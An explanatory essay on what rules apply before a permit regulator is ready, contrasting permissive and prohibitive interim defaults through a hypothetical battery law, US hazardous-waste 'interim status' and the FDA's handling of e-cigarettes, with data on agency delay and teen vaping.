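# What should apply before a permit regulator is ready: permissive and prohibitive interim rules

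## What a law leaves open when its regulator is not ready

A permit law forbids an activity and gives a public agency the power to allow it. Most countries have permit laws for building power stations, selling new medicines and flying airliners. To decide applications, the agency needs written rules, application forms, trained staff, agreed test methods and, often, outside laboratories competent to run the tests. A legislature cannot create these just by passing the law, and they are usually not ready until after the ban takes effect. The *gap period* starts when a permit law takes effect, or when a government accepts that an activity needs permits, and ends when the regulator can decide applications.

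Until a permit regulator is ready, some rule still governs the activity, whether or not anyone chose it. Under a *permissive default*, the activity stays lawful, or the authorities tolerate it, without a permit. Under a *prohibitive default*, it is unlawful unless the agency allows it case by case. Governments have had to settle which default applies to hazardous waste, e-cigarettes, genetic engineering, drones and self-driving cars, and they now face the same question for AI. Their answers have differed, and so has the behavior of developers, who may rush, wait, move elsewhere or break the rule.

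The word "permit" covers many kinds of permission. Biber and Ruhl (2016), in *The Permit Power Revisited*, note that the Administrative Procedure Act, which sets the ground rules for US federal agencies, mentions permits only once, in its definition of a license, alongside certificates, approvals, registrations and exemptions. They also distinguish specific permits from general ones. An agency issues a specific permit after studying one applicant's plans, and the permit binds only that applicant. For a general permit, the agency describes a category of activity, and anyone who fits the description may go ahead. An agency can write one general permit long before it could staff a thousand individual reviews, so the choice between them affects how long a gap lasts.

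The law professor Richard Epstein called permitting a "racket", according to Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship. Biber and Ruhl wrote partly in reply, arguing that a well-chosen type of permit makes regulation more responsive. Whatever its merits in general, Epstein's complaint is strongest when a law bans an activity without a permit before the regulator is ready to issue one, because the state has taken away the freedom to act and has no procedure for giving it back.

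### How a gap opens

Take an invented law on home batteries, the wall-mounted units that store solar power.

- **March 1, 2027.** The legislature passes the law. Nobody may sell a home battery without a permit from January 1, 2028, and the agency must publish its rules by the same date.
- **January 1, 2028.** The ban takes effect. The agency has a draft rule, six of the forty engineers it needs and no application form.
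- **May 23, 2029.** The agency publishes its final rules, 508 days late.
- **November 2029.** After two failed trials, the agency settles on a fire test.
- **March 2030.** It accredits the first two laboratories able to run that test.
- **April 1, 2030.** It has the staff and the evidence to decide applications, and it opens its doors to them.
- **October 1, 2030.** It grants the first permit.

The gap period runs from January 1, 2028 to April 1, 2030, or 27 months. A seller waits longer than that, because the agency still has to review the seller's file. The late rules account for 17 months of the gap, and the fire test and the laboratories account for the other ten.

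### How late regulators usually are

The 508-day figure comes from US federal rulemaking. Gersen and O'Connell (2008), in *Deadlines in Administrative Law*, found that agencies met the statutory deadline in 27 percent of rulemakings from 1988 to 2003, a result repeated in the Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay* (2018). Wu (2025), in *Statutory Deadlines for Agency Regulation*, cites the same study for the length of the delays. On average, agencies finished 386 days after the deadline, and 508 days after it for rules classed as significant. Deadlines still brought a rule forward by around 100 days, when the average rulemaking took 511 days.

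A newer count found a higher rate of compliance. Atherley (2015), in *Federal Agency Compliance with Congressional Regulatory Deadlines*, ran a script over the government's published agenda of rules for 1995 to 2014 and collected more than 4,320 statutory deadlines across 58 agencies. The entries for 2,684 of these showed whether the agency had acted in time, and agencies had met 47.4 percent of them. The test was generous, because Atherley counted temporary rules as final ones and assumed the first day of the month when an entry gave only the month of an action. The difference in period probably explains part of the gap from the earlier 27 percent, since Atherley's own estimate for the years before 1995, based on thin data, is below 21 percent. Compliance also varied with workload. Agencies met more than 70 percent of the deadlines that fell in 2000 but under 35 percent of those in 2011,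 when they were implementing new health-insurance and banking laws at the same time.

The record is no better for individual laws. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) missed 256 of 338 deadlines under the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act, according to a 2005 audit cited by the Congressional Research Service. The Dodd-Frank Act, the banking reform of 2010, called for more than 400 rules within a year, and Wu reports that agencies had written 224 of them by May 2023. Agencies miss deadlines partly because Congress asks for too much at once. A 1984 hazardous-waste law, for example, set at least 44 deadlines for the EPA, according to a court quoted by Mastrodimos (2023).

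All these figures cover only rules. A permit system also needs the steps that follow, so the figures probably understate how long a regulator takes to become ready. They also leave out rules that are never issued. Yackee and Yackee (2016) matched federal statutes to agency rules over forty years and found that agencies issue binding rules in response to only some of the authorizations Congress gives them.

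The United States has since cut its federal workforce, and Gavoor and Platt (2025), in *Agency Delay and the Courts*, expect the cuts to lengthen processing times across government, perhaps by more than at any time in a century. One early case fits this forecast. In May 2026, the aviation news outlet AIN reported that a May 2027 deadline for new safety standards on electric aircraft engines was at risk because a Trump order had sidelined the advisory committee that Congress had charged with the work. The order did not change the deadline, which Congress had set. Gaps often begin this way, when a deadline stays in force but the institution needed to meet it is missing.

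### Between free sale and a full ban

Suppose two companies want to sell home batteries during those 27 months. One is an established maker, in business since 2024, and the other is a startup whose first product is ready in mid-2028. Under a plain permissive default, both can sell throughout, and homeowners bear the risk of any defect the fire test would have caught. Under a plain prohibitive default, the established maker has to pull its batteries from shops on January 1, 2028, and the startup pays its engineers for two years with nothing to sell. Homeowners also lose out if the batteries were safe all along. Legislators and agencies can soften either result in several ways.

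| Device | How it works | Who bears the cost of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Application shield | A firm may operate lawfully from the moment it files a proper application until the regulator decides | The public, exposed to products nobody has yet reviewed |
| Legacy exemption | Products or sites already in use before a cut-off date escape some or all new duties (often called grandfathering) | Newcomers, and people exposed to the older products |
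| Case-by-case exemption | The agency gives individual permission for what is otherwise forbidden, before general rules exist | Applicants, above all small ones, and the staff who handle each request |
| Approval by silence | An application counts as approved if the regulator misses a deadline | The public, if the agency falls behind |
| Statutory hammer | A consequence written into the law takes effect automatically if the regulator or the applicant misses a date | Whomever the drafters aimed it at |
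| Non-enforcement | The agency leaves the ban in place but announces that it will not act on it for a time | The public, and firms that obeyed the ban while rivals sold |
| Capped pilot | The regulator allows early operation under limits on numbers, place or duration, so that it can learn | Firms, which cannot grow, and the people inside the pilot area |

The Clean Air Act has a model application shield. Under the text in the U.S. Code, a plant that has filed a timely and complete application for an operating permit does not violate the Act by operating without one while it waits, unless its own failure to supply information caused the delay. The EPA's regulation, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), keeps this protection in force until the authority takes final action. A company still needs a preconstruction permit before it builds, so the Act's interim rule is permissive for operating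 plants but prohibitive for new construction. This division makes sense because closing a working plant over a late file loses jobs and output, while a plant that has not been built can wait.

Hammers are harder to classify because they attach different consequences to a missed deadline. The 1984 waste law banned the disposal of certain hazardous wastes on land unless the EPA determined within 32 months that safety did not require the ban. A missed deadline would have hurt industry, which therefore had reason to want the EPA to act on time. Under a 1990 food-labeling law, the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) own draft rules would become binding if the agency missed a 24-month deadline. Congress has also put pressure on agencies directly, by withholding part of the budget of certain Department of Transportation offices until they issued a rule.

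A hammer takes effect without a lawsuit if the regulator misses its deadline, and the evidence suggests that hammers work. A case study summarized by the Congressional Research Service found that the FDA, which often missed deadlines, substantially met its hammer-backed deadline for food labels. But the agency neglected other duties, passed decisions to lower-level staff, and arguably had too little time for some of the science. A regulator in its first year has even less spare capacity than the FDA had.

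### When the legislature has not chosen

Some permit laws contain none of these devices, or none that suits a regulator's first years. The default rule then depends on drafting choices that legislators may have made without considering what would happen before the regulator was ready.

Whether an established maker can keep selling before the agency is ready depends first on the law's wording. If the battery law forbids selling without a permit from January 1, 2028, the ban binds on that day, even though the agency has no application form. If the law instead forbids selling except in compliance with the agency's rules, sellers have nothing to comply with until May 2029, and the natural reading is that they may sell until then. The maker's sales during those seventeen months would therefore be illegal under the first clause and legal under the second, though the two look interchangeable to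 a lay reader.

A law can also use its effective date to avoid requiring permits that do not yet exist. Some drafters start the ban a set number of days after the agency publishes its rules. But the agency then controls when the ban starts, and if it never finishes the rules, the activity stays unrestricted indefinitely. The Clean Air regulation ties its operating ban to a similar event, the date a plant's application is due under an approved permit program. Where no approved program exists, that clause does not apply.

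*A Primer on the Reviewability of Agency Delay and Enforcement Discretion* (Shedd and Garvey, 2014) describes how agencies routinely decide when to write rules and when to enforce a statute against violators. Its example is the Obama administration's announcement that agencies would not enforce specific parts of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health-insurance law. An agency can likewise make a prohibitive statute permissive in practice by announcing in a single notice that it will not enforce the prohibition. But sellers would still be breaking the law, and because the agency can withdraw its promise, insurers and investors may be unwilling to rely on it.

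An agency can decline to enforce a ban, but it cannot impose one that the legislature left out unless it has emergency powers or some older authority. It can therefore correct a mistaken prohibitive default more easily than a mistaken permissive one.

### Asking a court to hurry the agency

A startup shut out by a prohibitive default may want the regulator to move faster, and so may neighbors afraid of fires under a permissive one. In the United States, either can sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires agencies to conclude matters "within a reasonable time" and courts to compel action that an agency has unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed.

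The plaintiff has to identify a discrete step that the law requires. A statute normally meets this test if it says the agency "shall" issue rules, but not if it says the agency "may" act. In 2016 a federal appeals court rejected a claim about overfished river herring because the law allowed the agency to act but did not require it to. The provision also does not cover general enforcement policies, according to Open Casebook, a collection of teaching materials, which bases this on a Supreme Court ruling. An opponent of non-enforcement will probably need another legal ground.

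Where Congress set no deadline, most courts judge an agency's delay by a test from a 1984 case about telephone charges, *Telecommunications Research & Action Center v. FCC*. Judges look mainly at the length of the delay, any timetable Congress indicated and whether human health is at stake. They also consider the agency's competing priorities and the harm from waiting. The plaintiff need not prove bad faith. In the telephone case, the court tolerated a delay of five years. A year earlier, the same court had found three years too long for a rule on ethylene oxide, a gas that endangers the workers who handle it and their children, and gave the agency 30 days to propose one. One survey of decisions found that courts usually stop tolerating delay after two or three years.

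A missed statutory deadline strengthens the case for a court order, but how much depends on the court. The federal appeals courts for the Ninth and Tenth Circuits, which cover much of the western United States, hold that judges must then order the agency to act. The appeals court for the District of Columbia still weighs the circumstances. In its 1991 decision *In re Barr Laboratories*, it refused to intervene even though the FDA admitted that it had repeatedly broken a 180-day limit for deciding applications to sell generic drugs. Because the FDA was late with every applicant, an order for Barr would have moved one company to the front of the line and everyone else back a place. A new permit regulator facing its first wave of applications is in the same position. An approval-by-silence clause would have approved Barr's application on day 181, with whatever risk came from a drug the FDA had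 not examined.

A plaintiff who wins a suit over a late rule gets only a deadline, because judges can order an agency to issue a rule but cannot write it. Agencies do seem more likely to meet deadlines set by judges than those set by Congress. Atherley found that they met nearly 80 percent of just under 600 court-set deadlines. More than 500 of those deadlines applied to the EPA and the Department of the Interior, which have long experience with such suits, so the rate may not hold for a new regulator.

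Forcing a late rule through the courts can be slow. In 1993, a union and the advocacy group Public Citizen petitioned for workplace limits on hexavalent chromium, a compound that is dangerous to inhale. They sued over the delay in 1997 and lost. A second suit succeeded in 2002, and the final rule came out in February 2006, on the agreed schedule. Litigation can shorten a very long gap, but a two-year gap will usually end before any judge would call it unreasonable, and until then only the interim rule applies.

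Reformers disagree about how to deal with agency delay. Gavoor and Platt want courts to replace the 1984 test with a more structured look at the agency's operations, the deadlines Congress set and the effect on regulated parties. Wu wants courts to review an agency's rules more leniently if it issues them on time. Courts almost never offer this now, and only two of the 103 appellate decisions Wu found hinted at it. Wu concedes that the offer may never appeal to an agency whose leaders oppose the law they are meant to carry out. Under a permissive default, such leaders can also get what they want by doing nothing.

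### Five questions for any gap

Statutes alone are a poor guide to what happened before a regulator was ready, and a fair comparison of hazardous waste, drones and AI needs the same few facts about each.

Interim rules differ in what they allow, for whom, and for how long. What is allowed in practice may contradict the text of the ban, as it does when the ban is not enforced. A legacy exemption lets a company that made batteries in 2024 operate lawfully but makes a startup that enters in 2028 a violator, even if the startup's product is safer. The planned and actual lengths of the interim period both matter, since an arrangement that works for eighteen months can do serious damage over ten years.

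Gaps differ in how they end and in what developers do in the meantime. A gap may end with a finished rule, a hammer, a court order or a new statute, and some gaps never end. Under the same permissive default, the established battery maker might have spent its 27 months collecting fire-test data, or it might have sold as many units as it could before anyone reviewed them. The homeowners' safety depends on which one happened.

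## Hazardous waste sites in the United States: operating on an application

On November 19, 1980, it became illegal in the United States to treat, store or dispose of hazardous waste without a permit. EPA had no permit standards in force that day, so it could not issue permits. But thousands of landfills, waste ponds, incinerators and storage yards lawfully stayed open, because the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act of 1976 let existing sites operate on the basis of their permit applications. This arrangement, called *interim status*, combined an application shield with a cut-off date. Congress meant it to be temporary, but some sites could still lawfully rely on it in 1992.

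The Act gave EPA until April 1978 to write permit regulations, and the ban was to start six months after EPA published them. EPA published them in May 1980, two years late, which delayed the ban by two years.

### What an application bought

Under *Title 42* of the U.S. Code, a site could operate on an application if it existed on November 19, 1980, and its owner had notified EPA that it handled hazardous waste and had applied for a permit. The original cut-off for existing sites was October 21, 1976, the day the Act became law. That date would have outlawed every site that opened during the four years before the ban, so Congress changed it a month before the ban took effect.

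Mugdan and Adler, drawing on their work as EPA lawyers, describe a two-part application in *The 1984 RCRA Amendments*. Part A was a short form giving the site's location, the type of facility and how it operated. Part B contained the details on which EPA based its decision, such as how the tanks were built and how easily water passed through the soil. A site needed only Part A to get interim status. EPA would ask for Part B when it was ready to review it, and the owner then had at least six months to submit it.

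In return, the law treated the owner "as having been issued such permit" until EPA or an authorized state made a final decision. The protection lapsed if EPA or another plaintiff proved that the decision was late because the applicant had withheld information. Interim status was not the same as a permit in every respect. The Third Circuit (1994), a federal appeals court, explained that a site could not treat more waste than the capacity it had declared in Part A.

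EPA (1994) explains that Congress allowed this arrangement because it recognized that the agency would need time to issue permits to every site. When owners had missed the 1980 paperwork deadlines, EPA resorted to non-enforcement, sending them letters or orders that let them keep operating. Mugdan and Adler point out that citizens could still sue these owners for operating without a permit.

The rules for interim status were also less strict than those for a permit. Owners had to secure the site, train staff, analyze incoming waste and plan for emergencies. About 1,350 landfills, waste ponds and similar sites had until November 1981 to begin monitoring groundwater or show that they qualified for a waiver. The basic program needed at least four wells, one upstream of the waste and three downstream, so that comparing samples would reveal a leak. Owners also had to show that they could pay to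 close the site and compensate neighbors for accidents. They did not have to install liners, which EPA left to the permit stage. A larger omission, according to Bromm (1982) in *EPA's New Land Disposal Standards*, was that the interim rules made owners look for contamination but set no limit on it and required no remedy.

### New sites had to wait

A company that wanted to open a new site faced a prohibitive default, because it could not build without a permit. EPA had no basis for issuing one for a landfill. In December 1978 the agency had proposed uniform designs, which critics called inflexible. In February 1981 it proposed judging each site on its own risks, which critics found both too vague and too demanding.

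Bromm, an EPA attorney, describes how the agency resolved this problem. In February 1981 it issued temporary standards for new land disposal sites. These set mostly broad goals, left the engineering to each permit, and were to expire within two years. EPA planned a third attempt at permanent standards, but in November 1981 a federal judge ordered it to issue rules for existing sites by February 1982. An appeals court moved the deadline to July 15, 1982, and EPA published the rules on July 26. They took effect in January 1983, 26 months after the ban.

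Another obstacle arose in states that ran their own permit systems. When EPA adopted new standards, neither EPA nor the state could issue permits under them until the state had revised its rules, which could take two years. EPA amended its regulations so that it could issue the permits itself in the meantime.

The permanent standards kept separate rules for new and existing landfills. They required a new landfill to have a liner and a system for collecting the contaminated water that drains through waste, but exempted ground already covered with waste from both. EPA justified the exemption on safety grounds, since digging up old waste to put a liner under it could be more dangerous than leaving it alone. But, as critics told the agency, the exemption also covered places where adding a liner would have been neither dangerous nor expensive.

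### Permits, wells and inspections

EPA never had a firm count of the sites. By November 12, 1980, some 30,300 businesses had notified it that they treated, stored or disposed of hazardous waste, according to EPA (1980). In 1983 the agency expected about 8,000 sites to need permits, and by 1985 the figure was about 5,000, according to GAO, Congress's audit agency (then the General Accounting Office, now the Government Accountability Office). Many firms probably notified EPA as a precaution and later withdrew. Others never notified it, and GAO's *Hazardous Waste Facilities With Interim Status May Be Endangering Public Health* (1981) found that EPA had done little to look for them.

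EPA and the states issued permits very slowly. By the end of July 1983 they had issued 24, according to GAO's *Interim Report On Inspection, Enforcement, And Permitting Activities At Hazardous Waste Facilities* (1983). Twenty went to storage and treatment sites, three to incinerators and one to a landfill. The first permit standards had taken effect two years earlier, so the rate was one permit a month for 8,000 sites. The pace then increased, and GAO counted 80 permits by October. EPA still expected the work to last until 1990, and some of its regional officials said 1993. A landfill permit took an estimated three to four years, partly because almost every application arrived incomplete and went back to the owner several times. Of 50 land disposal sites that GAO reviewed later in the decade, 43 had no permit by 1987, seven years into their interim status.

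With permits so far off, public safety depended on the interim rules, and many owners broke them. In Illinois and North Carolina, 51 of the 65 sites that had to monitor groundwater were violating the requirements in June 1983. Seven had no wells, and at least 12 had wells in the wrong place. Massachusetts and California had inspected too few sites to know how well theirs complied. Massachusetts' only hydrogeologist had not taken part in these inspections. Cost explains some of the violations, although a North Carolina geologist estimated that the wells and a year of samples would cost about $16,800. Siting a well correctly was also difficult, and the states preferred to coach owners rather than punish them.

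By 1981, inspectors had visited only 12 percent of the interim sites in four EPA regions. By the end of 1982, state inspectors had visited 45 percent of those covered by five field offices. They found violations of the site rules on 393 inspections. Penalties totaled $142,375 across nine sites, under a law that allowed up to $25,000 a day. In 1981 GAO recommended more follow-up, staff and enforcement, but it later closed all five recommendations as not implemented because EPA considered its existing efforts adequate.

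### The November 1985 cut-off

Congress lost patience and passed the Hazardous and Solid Waste Amendments of 1984, which contained so much technical detail that Mugdan and Adler called Congress a regulatory agency in their subtitle. The law's main provisions took effect without further action by EPA.

The earliest change, effective May 8, 1985, required double liners under any new area of an interim landfill or waste pond. Mugdan and Adler pointed out that ground already holding waste counted as an existing area, so an owner could avoid the liners by spreading waste over as much land as possible before that date.

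The larger change came on November 8, 1985. Every land disposal site that already had interim status would lose it that day unless the owner had filed Part B, whether or not EPA had asked for it, and certified that the site complied with the groundwater and financial rules. EPA had until November 1988 to decide the land disposal applications it already held, until 1989 for incinerators, and until 1992 for everything else. Owners of incinerators and other sites also had to file Part B by a set date. If they missed it, their interim status would end at EPA's deadline unless the agency had acted by then.

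GAO's *Hazardous Waste* (1987) reports that 543 of 1,538 land disposal sites certified on time. The other 995, nearly two-thirds, lost the right to accept waste, and most seem to have stopped. GAO examined 133 of the sites that had not certified, concentrating on those EPA suspected of still accepting waste, and found that 93 had stopped by the deadline and 23 had not. EPA had moved to close all 23 or was planning to. At least four owners had wanted to certify but could not get liability insurance.

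The certificates were weaker evidence of safety than they looked. Of the doubtful certificates that GAO reviewed, EPA had ruled on 64 and rejected 12. It accepted others despite known problems, because proving that a well was in the wrong place could become what one official called a "battle of experts". One owner was sampling the wrong layer of groundwater and kept operating under an order to correct this.

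The owner of a site that lost interim status still had to make it safe by removing the waste or capping it, under a plan that EPA or the state had approved. EPA's regulations allowed about a year for this. By September 1986 regulators had approved 191 plans nationwide. In the three regions GAO visited, two of the 391 sites that had to close had finished closing. Officials blamed a shortage of staff, whom they had assigned to permit applications because those had a statutory deadline.

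### Bans that took effect if EPA was late

The 1984 amendments applied the same method to the waste itself. Congress wanted companies to treat hazardous waste before burying it, and EPA had to specify how much treatment was enough. The 32-month hammer was one of a series of deadlines. If EPA missed one, restrictions on land disposal would take effect automatically.

| Waste | EPA's deadline | If EPA missed it | What EPA did |
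|---|---|---|---|
| Solvents and dioxins | November 8, 1986 | No land disposal | Published its rule on November 7, 1986 |
| Liquids containing cyanide, toxic metals or strong acid, among others | July 8, 1987 | No land disposal | Published its rule on July 8, 1987 |
| First third of the remaining wastes | August 8, 1988 | Landfills and ponds only if they met the new liner standards and the producer certified that it had no practical alternative | Rule in force from August 8, 1988 |
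| Second third | June 8, 1989 | The same | Rule in force from June 8, 1989 |
| Last third | May 8, 1990 | No land disposal of any listed waste still without a standard | Issued its rule on May 8, 1990 |

The dates of the first four rules come from a copy of the federal table kept by J. J. Keller, a publisher of compliance guides. EPA (1990) announced the last rule. The milder penalty in the middle rows became known as the "soft hammer", and EPA gave it its own section in the 1988 rule.

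EPA had been two years late with its permit regulations and four years late with its landfill standards. Once missing a deadline would trigger an automatic ban, it issued all five rules on schedule, one of them with a day to spare. The automatic bans were not the only change, since EPA had new leadership after 1983 and Congress had authorized larger grants to the states. EPA could also postpone a ban where the country lacked the capacity to treat a waste, so issuing a rule on time did not always end untreated disposal on that date.

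### Whether every site could have closed in 1980

Defenders of interim status argue that closing every site at once was impossible. American industry was producing tens of millions of tons of hazardous waste a year, and without those sites factories would have had to shut down, stockpile their waste or pay someone to dump it illegally. Mugdan and Adler thought a wholesale closure would have disrupted the economy and made disposal worse.

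Critics can accept all of that and still object that neither owners nor EPA had a reason to hurry. An owner with interim status could sell landfill space without paying for the liners or clean-up that a permit would require. An owner who sent in a poor application got it back with comments, and the site stayed open in the meantime. EPA faced no penalty for taking ten years. The exception for applicants who held back information was meant to prevent stalling, but the agency or a private plaintiff had to prove that it applied.

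The later record supports the critics on how long interim status lasted, but not on whether the country needed it in 1980. On one day in 1985, 995 land disposal sites, nearly two-thirds of the total, lost their right to operate, which suggests that many were dispensable by then. But waste producers had had five years to find other places to send their waste, and many of the 995 sites were probably small or hardly in use. Nobody can say how much waste escaped during interim status. In 1995 GAO reported leaks into groundwater at 890 of 1,209 land disposal sites, but many of them had taken waste for decades before 1980.

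Under the Clean Water Act of 1972, a factory that had applied for a permit to discharge into a river did not break the law by discharging while its application was pending, but only until December 31, 1974. The 1976 waste law used nearly the same wording, including the exception for withheld information, but left out the date. The fixed date in the 1972 law meant that a factory that had filed a complete application became a violator on January 1, 1975 if the regulator had not yet decided on it. The 1984 amendments avoided this problem by making the loss of interim status depend on what the owner did. A site that filed on time and could truthfully certify compliance kept interim status even if EPA missed the 1988 deadline.

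## E-cigarettes in the United States: a permit rule that was not enforced

The Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act of June 2009 gave the FDA authority over tobacco for the first time. It bars companies from selling a *new tobacco product* without the agency's authorization. A product counts as new if it was not on the American market on February 15, 2007, so older cigarettes are permanently exempt. Most companies seek authorization by filing a short report in which they argue that the new product is "substantially equivalent" to one on sale in 2007, meaning it is the same or differs only in ways that raise no new health questions. A product with no such counterpart needs a full application, including studies of its health risks. The FDA must decide within 180 days whether selling it would be "appropriate for the protection of the public health", weighing the benefit to existing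 smokers against the risk that other people will take the product up.

Congress also wrote an application shield into the Act for products launched between February 15, 2007 and March 22, 2011. A company that filed an equivalence report by the later date could lawfully keep selling its product until the FDA ruled against it.

### The 2011 cut-off

The FDA issued instructions for applicants on January 5, 2011 (Felberbaum 2011, Associated Press), leaving companies eleven weeks to file. According to GAO's *New Tobacco Products* (2013), companies filed 3,165 reports on shielded products, 3,115 of them in the final three weeks. The FDA later put the total at nearly 3,600.

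For most of these reports, the agency took more than a year and a half just to check that the product fell under the Act and that the paperwork was complete. It made its first six decisions on equivalence reports of any kind in June 2013. The FDA was slow because it had to hire and train reviewers for a subject it had never regulated, and because it kept having to ask companies for missing information. It did not lack money. By late 2012 it had spent less than half of the nearly $1.1 billion it had collected in the fees that tobacco companies pay to fund the regulation.

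The shield also made review less urgent. The FDA (2018) reported that by March 2018 it had resolved 93 percent of more than 2,500 reports on products that companies could not sell until it ruled. It had resolved about 30 percent of the reports on shielded products, mostly because companies withdrew the reports, and had ordered 84 of those products off the market. Part of the difference arose because the reports on shielded products arrived all at once, but the Act also did not require the FDA to review them, and the products' makers were not losing sales. In April 2018 the agency dropped about 1,500 of these reports from review because the products seemed less likely to raise new health questions. Companies can sell those products indefinitely. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, an advocacy group, complained that at least 2,500 products had been on the market for more than seven years without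 any review.

### E-cigarettes come under the Act

The Act at first covered only cigarettes, loose cigarette tobacco and smokeless tobacco. The FDA could add other products by rule. It announced in April 2011 that it would add products such as e-cigarettes, and published the rule in May 2016. Until then, companies needed no authorization under the Act to sell an e-cigarette.

The rule took effect on August 8, 2016, making it illegal to sell about 25,000 products, including e-cigarettes, cigars and pipe tobacco, without authorization. The deadline to qualify for the Act's interim protection had passed five years earlier. Hardly any e-cigarettes had been on the market in February 2007, so most newer ones could not qualify as equivalent to an earlier product and needed full applications.

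The FDA responded by promising not to enforce the permit rule, for a limited time, against products already on sale on August 8, 2016. E-cigarette makers had two years to file full applications, and could then sell for one more year while the agency reviewed them. The FDA set an end date because it thought indefinite non-enforcement could put young people at risk. Products launched after August 8, 2016 got no grace period.

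In May 2017 the FDA extended the end date by three months. That August it moved the filing date for e-cigarettes to 2022 and removed the one-year limit on sales during review, so a company that filed could keep selling until the agency decided. The FDA planned to use the time to write rules on what an application should contain. It made the August changes in a guidance document, a statement of its policy, without inviting public comment.

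Few companies filed early, and by May 2019 the FDA had not taken final action on a full application for nearly two years. It also had trouble enforcing the ban on newer products, because it first had to establish when each one had gone on sale. In October 2018, according to the National Law Review, the agency wrote to 21 companies asking for proof that more than 40 products had been on the market on the cut-off date and had not changed since.

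### The 2019 ruling

The American Academy of Pediatrics and other health groups sued the FDA over the 2017 extension. The FDA relied on *Heckler v. Chaney*, a 1985 Supreme Court decision under which courts generally do not review an agency's choice not to enforce a law. In *American Academy of Pediatrics v. Food and Drug Administration* (2019), Judge Paul Grimm of the federal district court in Maryland rejected that defense and struck down the extension.

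Grimm reasoned that *Chaney* protects an agency's decision about whether a particular violation is worth its time. The FDA had excused every manufacturer for five years or more, which he likened to announcing that nobody would face charges for a certain crime. The Act also left the agency less freedom than the law in *Chaney*, because under it the FDA "shall" rule on applications within 180 days, and Congress had written a grace period for the first products under the Act but none for later ones. Grimm concluded that the extension in effect amended the statute. He held that even if the FDA had the power to do that, it would have had to ask for public comment first.

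The ruling did not rule out shorter periods of non-enforcement. Both sides agreed that the FDA could give newly covered products some time to comply, and the health groups did not challenge the 2016 timetable, which the agency had adopted after public comment. A decision by one district judge also does not bind other courts.

### Ten months to file, and the case for leaving products on sale

Striking down the extension revived filing dates that had already passed, which would have exposed almost every e-cigarette to enforcement at once. Even the health groups did not want that, and they proposed allowing 120 days for filing and up to a year of sales during review. The FDA replied that a four-month deadline could abruptly clear the market, creating a "genuine risk" that former smokers addicted to nicotine would return to cigarettes.

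A serious objection to a prohibitive default for e-cigarettes is that a strict ban on unreviewed products would remove them from sale but leave deadlier cigarettes, since those from before 2007 can stay on the market whatever the FDA does. E-cigarettes are probably less harmful, but it was unknown how many people would have gone back to smoking without them. The FDA told the court that it did not have enough data to say whether e-cigarettes help people quit. Randomized trials have since strengthened the industry's case, and the medical-evidence group Cochrane has concluded from them that more smokers quit with nicotine e-cigarettes than with patches or gum. However, the trials do not measure how many former smokers would relapse if their e-cigarettes were taken off the market.

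The objection is a reason to leave products on sale, but not to excuse their makers from applying. The 2017 extension did both, and Grimm separated them in his July 2019 order. The order adopted a timetable that the FDA had offered as an alternative, with ten months for filing and up to one year of sales after that. The agency could grant case-by-case exemptions from the filing deadline for good cause, and could still decide whether to act against companies that missed it.

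Grimm justified a fixed date by citing what he called a "shockingly low rate of filings". Manufacturers blamed the lack of final rules and a shortage of accredited laboratories. The FDA replied that it had issued 1,070 equivalence orders and authorized 12 full applications without final rules. Small companies had a better argument about the laboratories, since they could not afford to run the tests themselves. Manufacturers could also argue that they had relied on the agency's own dates. But the plaintiffs' reply brief (2019) quoted the acting FDA commissioner, Ned Sharpless, as saying that nobody at the agency still thought the 2022 date had been a good idea.

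### Millions of applications

The pandemic moved the filing deadline from May to September 9, 2020. By February 2021, according to CSP Daily News, a trade publication for convenience stores, the FDA had processed full applications for more than 4.8 million products from 230 companies. The final total was more than 6.5 million products from more than 500 companies. These numbers overstate the variety on the shelves, because each combination of flavor, nicotine strength and bottle size counts as a separate product. One company, JD Nova, accounted for about 4.5 million of the products, and the FDA rejected its applications as incomplete in August 2021.

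On October 5, 2021, the FDA published its final rules on what an application must contain: *Content and Format of Substantial Equivalence Reports* (2021) and a companion rule for full applications. The filing deadline had passed almost thirteen months earlier, and the year during which the court tolerated sales had also ended. The FDA had refused hundreds of thousands of flavored products within that year but had not ruled on Juul, for years the best-selling brand. It refused Juul's application in June 2022, suspended the refusal within weeks, and authorized the product in July 2025, five years after Juul applied. Juul sold its e-cigarettes throughout those five years.

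### What the school survey shows

The main evidence on teenage vaping is the National Youth Tobacco Survey, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) runs with the FDA. Each year, between about 14,500 and 30,000 students in grades 6 to 12 fill in a confidential questionnaire. They are chosen by sampling counties, then schools within them, then classes. The table gives the percentage who had used an e-cigarette on at least one of the previous 30 days. The survey usually takes place in the first half of the year, so the 2016 figures predate the FDA's rule.

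| Year | High school (%) | Middle school (%) | Federal authorization rule at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 1.5 | 0.6 | None for e-cigarettes |
| 2012 | 2.8 | 1.1 | None |
| 2013 | 4.5 | 1.1 | None |
| 2014 | 13.4 | 3.9 | None |
| 2015 | 16.0 | 5.3 | None |
| 2016 | 11.3 | 4.3 | None |
| 2017 | 11.7 | 3.3 | Not enforced; applications due in 2018 |
| 2018 | 20.8 | 4.9 | Not enforced; applications due in 2022 |
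| 2019 | 27.5 | 10.5 | Not enforced; applications due in 2022 |
| 2020 | 19.6 | 4.7 | Applications due within months |
| 2021 | 11.3 | 2.8 | Sales tolerated during review |
| 2022 | 14.1 | 3.3 | Court's year of tolerance over |
| 2023 | 10.0 | 4.6 | The same |
| 2024 | 7.8 | 3.5 | The same |

E-cigarette use among high-school students more than doubled between 2017 and 2019, while the FDA was not enforcing the ban. Grimm thought the extension had arguably given companies time to attract young users and get them addicted. Juul had gone on sale in 2015, and full enforcement from August 2016 would have taken it off the legal market before its popularity with teenagers surged. The CDC linked the 2018 jump in use to Juul and similar devices, which are small, easy to hide and high in nicotine.

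The survey cannot show how much of the rise came from non-enforcement, because every state was under the same federal policy, which leaves no comparison group. Use had already reached 16 percent in 2015, when there was no authorization rule to enforce, and it was lower in 2017, when the FDA was ignoring violations. The 2017 extension can explain little of what students reported in early 2018. Under the original timetable, applications were not due until August 2018, and companies that filed on time could have kept selling until August 2019, after that year's survey had closed. Only companies that failed to file would have had to stop sooner.

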